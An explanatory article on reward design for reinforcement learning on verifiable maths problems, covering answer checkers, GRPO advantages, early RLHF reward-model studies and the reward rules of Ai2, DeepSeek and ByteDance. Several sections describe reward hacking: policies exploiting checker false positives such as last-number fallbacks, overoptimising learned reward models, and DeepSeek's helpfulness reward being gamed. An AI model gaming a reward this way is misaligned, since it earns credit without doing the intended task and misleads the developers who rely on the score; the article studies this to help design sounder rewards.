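# Reward design for verifiable maths problems in reinforcement learning, and how hand-written rewards bias models or get gamed

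## How a maths answer is turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model answers a problem many times, the program compares each final answer with a stored correct one, and training makes the accepted responses more likely. Mathematics suits this method because so many maths problems have a numerical answer. Reward design means deciding what the program accepts and what bonuses or penalties it adds, such as a small bonus for laying out the answer properly or a penalty for length. People write these rules by hand. The model learns whatever the rules reward, which may be better mathematics but may also be a formatting habit or a way of getting wrong answers accepted.

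### The training loop

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. If it attempts the same problem twenty times, it can therefore produce twenty different solutions, some right and some wrong. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert summarises the method as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating over the same data. The model is called the policy, and the number assigned to each response is called the reward.

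The Chinese company DeepSeek published one of the better documented runs, in which it trained a model called R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every training step and updated the model on the resulting 512 responses. It repeated this for 10,400 steps and never gave the model a worked solution to copy. The share of problems the model solved in a single attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's only feedback was one number per response, so its training depended heavily on how that number was calculated.

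In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes indirectly from people. Annotators compare responses, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. The reward model's score is then used as the reward. Lambert illustrates the difference from RLVR with two prompts. A request to explain opportunity cost has no single right response, so scoring one means judging its clarity, accuracy and completeness. A request for the sum of all primes below 20 has the answer 77, so a one-line comparison yields 1 or 0. The training algorithm can be the same in both cases. Lambert adds in *Lecture 5*, a set of course slides, that the clean split is a teaching device and rare in practice, since developers now mix several kinds of reward in one training run.

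### One problem through a checker

Suppose a problem asks for the probability of getting exactly one head in two tosses of a fair coin. Two of the four equally likely outcomes qualify, so a model might write 2/4, 1/2 or 0.5. The dataset stores a single reference answer, 1/2, written in LaTeX as `\frac{1}{2}`. The checker, which most papers call a verifier, is the procedure that decides whether a response earns the reward. It should return 1 for all three forms and 0 for a wrong answer such as 1/4. A rule-based checker uses only written rules.

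Developers append an instruction to the prompt, such as "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within `\boxed{}`", the wording in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025). In LaTeX, `\boxed{}` draws a frame around a result. The grading program searches for this command to find the answer in what may be thousands of words of working.

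The program next extracts the answer, usually from the last box in the response, since a model may box an intermediate result or change its mind. It counts braces so that the inner braces of `\frac{1}{2}` do not cut the answer short. Implementations differ in how they handle responses with no box. The checker in *Entropy Regularization* (2026) also accepts an explicit "the final answer is", but nothing looser, because taking the last number in the text would credit a response if the last number in its working happened to equal the reference answer. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a checker adapted from the evaluation code of the Qwen2.5-Math models, does fall back on the last number. If the reference answer were 4, it would give full marks to a response that broke off at "so there are 4". Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used open-source library, applies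 a ranked list of patterns, from the most specific answer format to the vaguest, and gives priority to the last match within each pattern.

Cleaning, which the papers call normalisation, removes differences in typing that don't affect the mathematical meaning. ModelScope's code strips spaces, dollar signs and a trailing full stop, rewrites 2/4 as `\frac{2}{4}`, and deletes unit words from a list that includes "mph" and "monkey". NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* has its own list, which includes "dollars", "inches" and "ways". Rule-based checkers contain many such choices, each based on a guess about how models write.

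The checker runs the comparisons that need the least compute first. If the two cleaned strings match exactly, it returns 1, as it does for the response that boxed 1/2. The other two responses fail this first check because 0.5 and `\frac{2}{4}` are different strings from `\frac{1}{2}`.

A numeric test then converts the model's answer and the reference answer to decimals and accepts the model's answer if the two are close enough. This matches 0.5 with 2/4, provided the code can evaluate a LaTeX fraction. ModelScope's numeric step converts only plain decimals and leaves fractions to the next step. ModelScope accepts 0.33333 for a third because its tolerance is one part in ten thousand, while *Entropy Regularization* rejects it because its tolerance is one in a million.

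Answers that are still undecided go to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy parses both answers into expressions, subtracts one from the other and simplifies the result. If the result is zero, the answers are equal. This step is needed for answers such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, which have no decimal values to compare. Some model outputs take a very long time to simplify, so *Entropy Regularization* stops each computation after five seconds.

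The checker is designed to return 1 for 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4, and 0 for 1/4. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four real checkers on mathematically equivalent rewrites of reference answers. One was a cascade of exactly these three comparisons. Its parser crashed on all 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 2/4, so it returned no verdict on them. Math-Verify in its default setting accepted them all. The string normaliser derived from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on an earlier DeepSeek maths model, rejected about a quarter of the rewrites in a group that covers fractions and decimals.

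The method used to check an answer can depend on which software happens to be installed. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* calls Math-Verify if the user has installed it. Otherwise it compares strings after deleting spaces, commas and a few layout commands, so 0.5 does not match 1/2.

A checker can also be strict on purpose. Math-Verify can repair malformed LaTeX, reading "frac13" as 1/3, and this leniency is useful when grading a finished model. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes an older evaluator that could not extract a boxed 5 and marked 0.333333 wrong when the reference answer was 1/3. For training rewards, though, Hugging Face recommends turning the repairs off, so that the model earns the point only if it writes valid LaTeX. A correctness reward, which depends only on whether the checker accepts the final answer, can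 therefore still depend on how that answer is formatted.

### From rewards to updates

Once each response has its 1 or 0, the training algorithm has to convert these numbers into changes to the model. Much of the work on maths uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops that network and uses the other responses to the same problem as the yardstick. For a group of G responses, the advantage of response i is

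A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

that is, its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With four responses the arithmetic is short:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
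| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| all equal | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The standard deviation in these figures is computed by dividing by the number of responses. Some code divides by one fewer, which gives a single success among four responses +1.5 instead of +1.73. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, group size and the variety of rewards among the factors that change how informative the estimate is.

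When rewards are either 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on the share of responses the checker accepted, called q in *Token Hidden Reward* (2025). An accepted response gets √((1 − q)/q) and a rejected one gets −√(q/(1 − q)). The fewer responses are accepted, the larger the advantage each accepted one gets. In a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used, a single accepted response gets +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. If 15 are accepted, the one rejected response gets −3.87.

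GRPO applies this figure to every token in the response, so with a correctness reward it can't distinguish the good parts of a solution from the bad ones. If two mistakes cancel and the box holds the right answer, the mistakes become more likely too. GRPO also clips the update, which limits how much the objective can gain from shifting a response's probability in one go, and DeepSeek added a small penalty for drifting too far from a recent copy of the model.

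If all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens with problems the model always solves or never solves. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. Lambert lists a precaution that takes less compute, in which several developers test each problem on the model before training and keep those it solves roughly 20 to 80% of the time.

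Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the rewards, so rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that many implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. A developer may intend a 0.1 bonus for tidy formatting as a small incentive. But when every answer in a group is wrong and only one response is tidy, the bonus alone determines the advantages, and the tidy response gets as large an advantage as if its reward were 1.

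### When the checker is wrong

A false negative is a correct response that the checker rejects, and a false positive is a wrong response that it accepts. Because advantages are relative, an error on one response also changes the update for the rest of its group. For example, if four correct solutions to the coin problem end in 1/2, 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4, a checker that only compares strings gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. A perfect checker would reward all four equally and produce no update, but this one pushes the model away from two correct solutions with an advantage of −1 each. The model can avoid the penalty by writing fractions in lowest terms, so this particular error may do little harm in the long run, although some of the training goes into matching the dataset's answer format.

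A sensible rule in ModelScope's code produces false positives. The numeric test compares the answer with the reference, the reference divided by 100 and the reference multiplied by 100, so that a response of 50% can match a stored 0.5. A bare 50 and 0.005 also pass, though neither is the correct probability in the coin problem.

What counts as an error depends on what the developers wanted. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that if the goal is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive. They separate random errors, which occur regardless of what the response contains, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of it, such as its format or a keyword. A model can't learn to cause random errors, but it can learn to cause systematic ones if it already writes the triggering feature often enough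 for the reward to reinforce it. GRPO makes whatever the checker accepts more likely, so training reinforces these exploitable false positives in the same way as correct answers.

Reward hacking occurs when the model earns more reward without doing better, or while doing worse, at the intended task. The model doesn't need to plan this. When a response that should fail happens to pass the checker, it gets a positive advantage, so the model produces it more often in the next round and earns more reward. To detect reward hacking, experimenters also need to measure the true reward, which is what a perfect checker would have given.

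By default, Hugging Face's Math-Verify library rejects any answer written as an inequality when the reference answer is an interval such as (1, 2). The rule is meant to stop a model that is asked to solve an inequality from copying the question into the answer box. An algebra program might well accept the copy, because it is mathematically equivalent to the solution. However, the rule also rejects 1 < x < 2, which is a correct solution, so users can switch the rule off. It is hard to see how a rule that checks only the form of an answer could block copied questions without also rejecting some correct solutions.

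### Which problems a program can check

DeepSeek's maths training data shows roughly which problems suit automatic checking. Its 26,000 questions run from exam questions and regional contests to international olympiads, and each one ends in a number, an expression or an equation that a program can match against a reference answer. The answer must be short and already known, and a program must be able to recognise it when it is written in a different form. The difficulty of the mathematics hardly matters. An olympiad problem with the answer 5 is far easier to check than a child's explanation of why two odd numbers add up to an even one.

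Recognising a correct answer causes the most trouble in practice. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which presents olympiad-level benchmarks, names two obstacles even for short answers: getting the model to write something a program can parse, and matching expressions that look different but mean the same. The FrontierMath benchmark avoids both by admitting only problems whose answers are numbers or objects that SymPy can represent, which narrows the range of problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* instead prompts a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to extract the final answer and judge it, and reports that the results nearly match those of human graders. A model-based checker can handle many more ways of writing an answer. Agreement with humans on a benchmark does not show how well the checker would work as a reward, because models are not trained against a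 benchmark's grader, and *DeepSeek-R1* warns that rewards assigned by a model become easier to exploit as training goes on.

Answers to multiple-choice questions are trivial to check, and DeepSeek used 22,000 such questions for science subjects, with four to eight options each. However, a model that guesses at random among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time, and the algorithm then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess.

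A problem can be verifiable without having one correct answer. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, the 2024 training recipe that gave RLVR its name, recalls that the method was going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". "Verifiable" fitted better because there are many correct ways to write a program, and tests can check any of them. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are also verifiable, since software can check them step by step.

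A proof in ordinary prose has no final answer that a program can check. Its last line is the statement to be proved, so a program that compared only endings would accept any text that finished by repeating the question. A checker has to judge the steps, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may share almost none. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training data because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. Open questions, such as a request for an essay or for the clearest explanation of a theorem, lack even an agreed standard to check against. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of training steps.

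## What early training with learned reward models showed

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained reward models on human judgements and maths answers, then used them to guide language models, first in writing summaries and later in school maths. Their experiments measured how learned rewards fail, and those failures explain much of the later interest in rule-based rewards.

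### What labellers reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They showed labellers four responses to the same text and asked for the best one. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and Proximal Policy Optimization then trained the policy to score well on it. The reward included a penalty:

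R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to text x, π is the policy, ρ is the original language model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. In a test without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive text ended up producing strings of repeated words.

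The summariser trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its output to the datasets' human-written summaries in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases. But they preferred a summary that simply copied the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's output in 55% of Reddit cases and 60% of news cases.

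The copying model was more accurate than a model trained to imitate human summaries. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model had made only supported statements in 26 and 29 of them, compared with 8 and 19 for the imitation model. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The experiment could not show whether labellers favoured copying because it was accurate or because it was easy to check. Two researchers picked the same best summary out of four about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time (guessing would give 25%). The reward model had learned the labellers' choices, which did not quite match what the researchers wanted.

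In one run, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing fluent English but was trained towards the lowest-rated text. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Hand-written rewards are vulnerable to the same mistake, since flipping the sign of a correctness reward would train a model to give wrong answers.

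### Pushing too hard against a reward model

OpenAI took more care over the labels in its next summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team collected comparisons in large batches, trained labellers in detail and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The results improved a great deal. Labellers preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

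The team then used an earlier version of the reward model to train a range of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties, which allowed more optimisation, and asked labellers to rate the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, the labellers' ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

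A policy could exploit biases in a reward model, such as a bias towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also optimised ROUGE, a fixed formula that scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one, but quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models. A fixed formula is a good reward only if it captures what people want, and nobody had such a formula for summaries.

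Human ratings cost too much to trace the decline in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used an existing reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised against each proxy with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and tracked the gold score.

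The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy's own score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold curves, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Each unit of distance brings a gain of α at first, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the policy has lost the whole benefit. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so the position of its peak is very sensitive to β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples and then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, although the 60-fold increase in samples only moves d from about 2.4 to about 3.2.

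In the reinforcement learning runs, a single α fitted every proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher with larger reward models. More training comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. The KL penalty, the standard safeguard since Ziegler and colleagues, only had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

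Their design leaves out the failure Ziegler and colleagues found. If the gold score is the truth by definition, labels can't differ from what people really want, so a summariser that copied because its labellers liked copying would count as a success. The proxies and the gold model were also similar networks, so their errors may be correlated in a way that human and machine errors are not.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without training a reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold score. The decline in gold score therefore doesn't require a separate reward model. The effect of the amount of preference data is less well understood, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*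 (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for it.

### A reward model for school maths

Unlike summaries, maths problems have a final answer that a program can compare with a stored one. OpenAI first used such answers to train a reward model. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The paper's reward model, called a verifier, was a trained network, not a rule-based checker.

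Cobbe and colleagues first trained a generator model on written solutions. It then produced 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They trained a verifier to predict these labels. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 new solutions and the verifier picked one. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. With few training problems, the verifier did not help. The researchers thought this was because it memorised answers before learning what correct reasoning looks like.

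The share of problems solved rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores unusually highly. Such solutions may be rare, but a large enough sample will contain one, and the verifier will choose it. Gao and colleagues later measured a similar decline, although here the search did not train the generator. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggested to the researchers that the verifier often relied on coarse cues and did not check the working thoroughly.

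The verifier's training labels also included false positives, because they counted a solution as correct if it reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues did not report how common these false positives were. They also never used the verifier as a training reward, so their results don't show how quickly a policy would have learned to exploit it.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

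*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, compared outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer, with process rewards, which depend on whether each step of the working is right. The comparison used GSM8K and a language model with 70 billion parameters.

In the outcome-based approach, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the correct final answer, and repeated this for up to five rounds. In the process-based approach, it learned to imitate complete human solutions. Some versions added a reward model, trained either on final answers (an outcome reward model) or on human judgements of each step (a process reward model). The researchers used these reward models to choose among solutions at test time, to select training examples, or both.

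They reported two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems answered wrongly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one step that human raters judged wrong. The brackets show how much the results depended on the raters. The low figure counts only errors that both raters saw, and the high figure counts errors that either one saw.

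| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Error in the working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Correct final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
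| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Reinforcement learning on an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

In the first two rows the final-answer errors are almost equal, but the model trained only on answers made mistakes in its working far more often. It reached the right answer through faulty reasoning on about 15% of all problems, compared with about 9% for the model that imitated people. In one example, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and doubled the 6 to get 12, which is correct, so a checker that compares only final answers would give the solution full marks.

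The drop from 12.4% to 5.5% is harder to explain, because the outcome reward model was not trained on step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that a network can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. This suggests that the learned reward model did something useful that a plain answer check did not.

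Several things limit the comparison. The bracketed ranges are wide, and those for the first two rows overlap. The process reward model had labels for only 1,560 solutions and started from the outcome reward model's weights, so the two were never fully separate. The researchers kept whichever of five rounds had the lowest final-answer error on the test set, which would hide a later decline of the kind Gao and colleagues found. They also warned that bad working in maths usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding answers may improve reasoning more there than elsewhere. They advised rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists and rewarding the process otherwise.

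OpenAI researchers reached a different conclusion on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). They used MATH, a dataset of much harder problems than GSM8K, and models built on GPT-4. Labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. The released dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more information from each label, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model, since the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

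Both kinds of reward model then chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. Lightman and colleagues report that the process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems and the outcome reward model for 72.4%, while a majority vote got 69.6%. On 234 questions from recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the process model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the outcome model got slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, which Cobbe and colleagues had also found with their model, but the process model did not.

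These two reward models had learned from very different data, so the researchers ran a second test on smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and gave the same solutions three kinds of label: one for each step, one for whether all the steps were right, and one for whether the final answer matched. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, and final-answer labels gave the worst when the researchers compared all three at the largest size. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to the extra information they carry. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so a label marking the whole solution wrong gives a network little information, whereas a step label locates the first mistake.

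They also suggested that DeepMind may have found a near tie in final-answer error because it used too few step labels. In their own small-scale test, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better only when there were more of them. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different problems and base models, and nobody reran the GSM8K comparison with more labels.

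Even a process reward model needs a hand-written rule to combine its step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, which creates a slight bias against longer solutions. If every step scores 0.98, ten steps give 0.82 and twenty give 0.67, though the longer solution may be just as sound. Using the lowest step score instead removes this effect and solved 77.6% of problems, so the bias did little harm when choosing among finished solutions. It might have done more harm if a policy had been trained on the product, since the policy could learn to write fewer steps. The study could not test this because it included no reinforcement learning.

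### Why developers looked for rules

The most visible drawback of learned reward models was the amount of human labelling they needed. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labellers' time, and Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels to produce the 800,000 in their PRM800K dataset. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) calls hiring experts to mark steps difficult to scale and tries to automate it. PRM800K is still in use, for instance in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). A reference answer takes far less human work. Uesato and colleagues put the human input at one to four tokens per question, against hundreds for a full solution, and a program can reuse the same answer to check every response the model writes to that question.

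Reward models also go out of date during training, because the policy changes and its responses look less and less like the ones people judged. Ziegler and colleagues therefore retrained the reward model 19 times within a run as new labels came in. This made the software hard to debug, and some bad labels entered training before anyone had identified the labeller as unreliable. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, should add βd log k to the final score, but they did not test it. When Lightman and colleagues repeatedly retrained the model that selected solutions for labelling, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the results were no better. The problem isn't universal, as Uesato and colleagues saw no significant benefit from retraining when they started from a model that had imitated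 human solutions. A stored answer never needs retraining, but a policy can drift towards ways of writing the answer that the checker's rules don't cover.

Models still exploited learned rewards whenever researchers searched or trained hard enough. Step labels reduced this in tests by Lightman and colleagues, but those tests only chose among solutions from a fixed generator. Later work has confirmed that the true score rises and then falls, and has weakened the hope that scoring steps would prevent this. Process reward models often fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, according to research cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on them can learn to exploit their flaws. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps brings back the gameability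 that RLVR removed for final answers. Written rules can still be gamed, for example when a checker credits the last number in an unfinished response, but a developer can read the code and correct the flaw. DeepSeek used written rules to check R1-Zero's maths answers.

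## How developers of reasoning models built their rewards

In late 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, published the reward rules it had used on large models. Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and ByteDance, had done the same by spring 2025. All four developers rewarded correct final answers, but they differed on what else to reward, which problems to leave out, and whether a program or a language model should check the answers.

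### Ten points for a correct answer

Ai2 introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tulu 3* (2024), its account of training a family of open models. It kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Ai2 picked 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. The reward's size matters only relative to β, the strength of the penalty. Ai2 set β to 0.05 for its final model with 8 billion parameters, so the logarithm in the penalty would have to reach 200 to cancel out the reward for a correct answer.

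Other researchers had already rewarded models for correct maths answers, but Ai2 made the method one stage in training a general assistant. Only about half of its 29,946 prompts were maths problems (7,473 from GSM8K and 7,500 from MATH). The rest gave instructions, and a program could check whether the model had followed them.

For GSM8K, the checker took the last number in the response as the answer. This rule can credit a response that is cut off at a number that happens to be correct, but Ai2 also gave a −10 penalty to any response that hit the length limit before finishing, so an unfinished response could never score higher than a finished but wrong one.

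MATH answers were harder to extract because models often didn't use the requested answer format, even after seeing examples of it. Ai2 wrote a "flex" rule that checks a fixed closing phrase, the last answer inside a set marker, and the text between the last two dollar signs, which enclose formulas in LaTeX. Switching from the closing phrase alone to the flex rule sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points, with no change to the model. By comparison, the whole RLVR stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 42.0% to 43.7% and its GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%.

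The 10-point difference comes from grading finished models. Ai2 also used the flex rule in training, but the comparison doesn't show how a model would have developed if trained under the stricter rule. It might have learned the closing phrase within a few hundred steps, or it might have missed the reward for many correct solutions before learning it.

Ai2 also tried adding a reward model's score to the correctness reward on GSM8K, at six values of β. The correctness reward worked better alone, and the extra score mostly seemed to add noise. But Ai2 got its best GSM8K results when it initialised the value network in Proximal Policy Optimization from a general reward model.

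Overoptimisation persisted after a checker replaced the reward model. When Ai2 weakened the KL penalty and the model drifted further from its starting point, the model's average score across all benchmarks usually fell. Some runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but did worse on other tests. This differs from what Gao and colleagues measured, because the checker could remain perfectly accurate on maths while the model lost abilities that the checker did not test.

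### DeepSeek's two rules

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero two rewards and added them with equal weight. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between two designated tags, which made the reasoning easy to separate from the answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company placed no constraints on the content of the reasoning because it wanted to see what the model would develop by itself.

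If the format reward is also worth 1, a group of four responses can show what equal weighting does under GRPO:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, with tags | 2 | +1.41 |
| Correct, without tags | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, with tags | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, without tags | 0 | −1.41 |

A correct answer without tags is reinforced no more than a wrong answer with them. Once every response has the tags, though, they all get the same bonus, so it no longer affects the advantages. This probably happened early in training, since writing two tags is much easier than solving competition problems.

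DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, whether trained on outcomes or on steps, because it had run into reward hacking with such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them also takes a lot of compute and complicates the whole process.

The two rules did not reward readable reasoning, which users care about. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a language reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. DeepSeek accepted a slight loss of performance to make the text more readable.

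R1 also had to handle requests with no checkable answer, and for these DeepSeek did train reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. To build the helpfulness model's training data, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, judge each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order. It averaged the verdicts and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning.

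DeepSeek reported that training still exploited the helpfulness reward model. It published a plot in which the reward keeps rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, get worse, and it attributed the decline to biases in the reward model. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because more steps could lead to reward hacking.

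The plot is weaker evidence than the curves from Gao and colleagues. The helpfulness model had learned only from questions that needed no reasoning, and Codeforces measures programming. The policy may have learned to exploit the helpfulness model's biases, or it may have become more helpful in conversation and lost some programming skill. Human ratings of the responses, like those Stiennon and colleagues collected, would show which explanation is right. Either explanation is a good reason to keep such training short.

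### Choosing problems that are easy to check

Developers can also prevent checking errors by changing the problems. Moonshot AI removed easily guessed types of problem from the training data for its Kimi k1.5 model. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes how ByteDance rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the model had to supply the answer itself. DeepSeek, however, kept multiple-choice questions for science subjects despite the risk of lucky guesses.

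ByteDance started with several hundred thousand competition-grade problems, over 80% of them in maths and the others in physics and chemistry. It removed questions with missing information or unclear wording. It then had an existing ByteDance model answer each remaining question several times, and removed any question the model got right every time.

ByteDance then looked for wrong reference answers, which cause both false negatives and false positives because the checker rejects correct responses and accepts any that repeat the mistake. Strong reasoning models answered each question several times. ByteDance flagged a reference answer if the models disagreed with it but agreed with one another, or if they disagreed with it after very little reasoning. Human experts then checked the flagged cases. A wrong reference answer would go unnoticed if the models made the same mistake. About 100,000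 problems remained after the whole process.

ByteDance also altered problems so that as many answers as possible were integers. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University had taken this idea furthest a month earlier in *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system. The team found it hard to write rules that could parse every kind of formula, so it kept or created only problems with integer answers. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c, so an answer of (3 + √5)/2 became 10. The resulting dataset contains about 17,000 problems.

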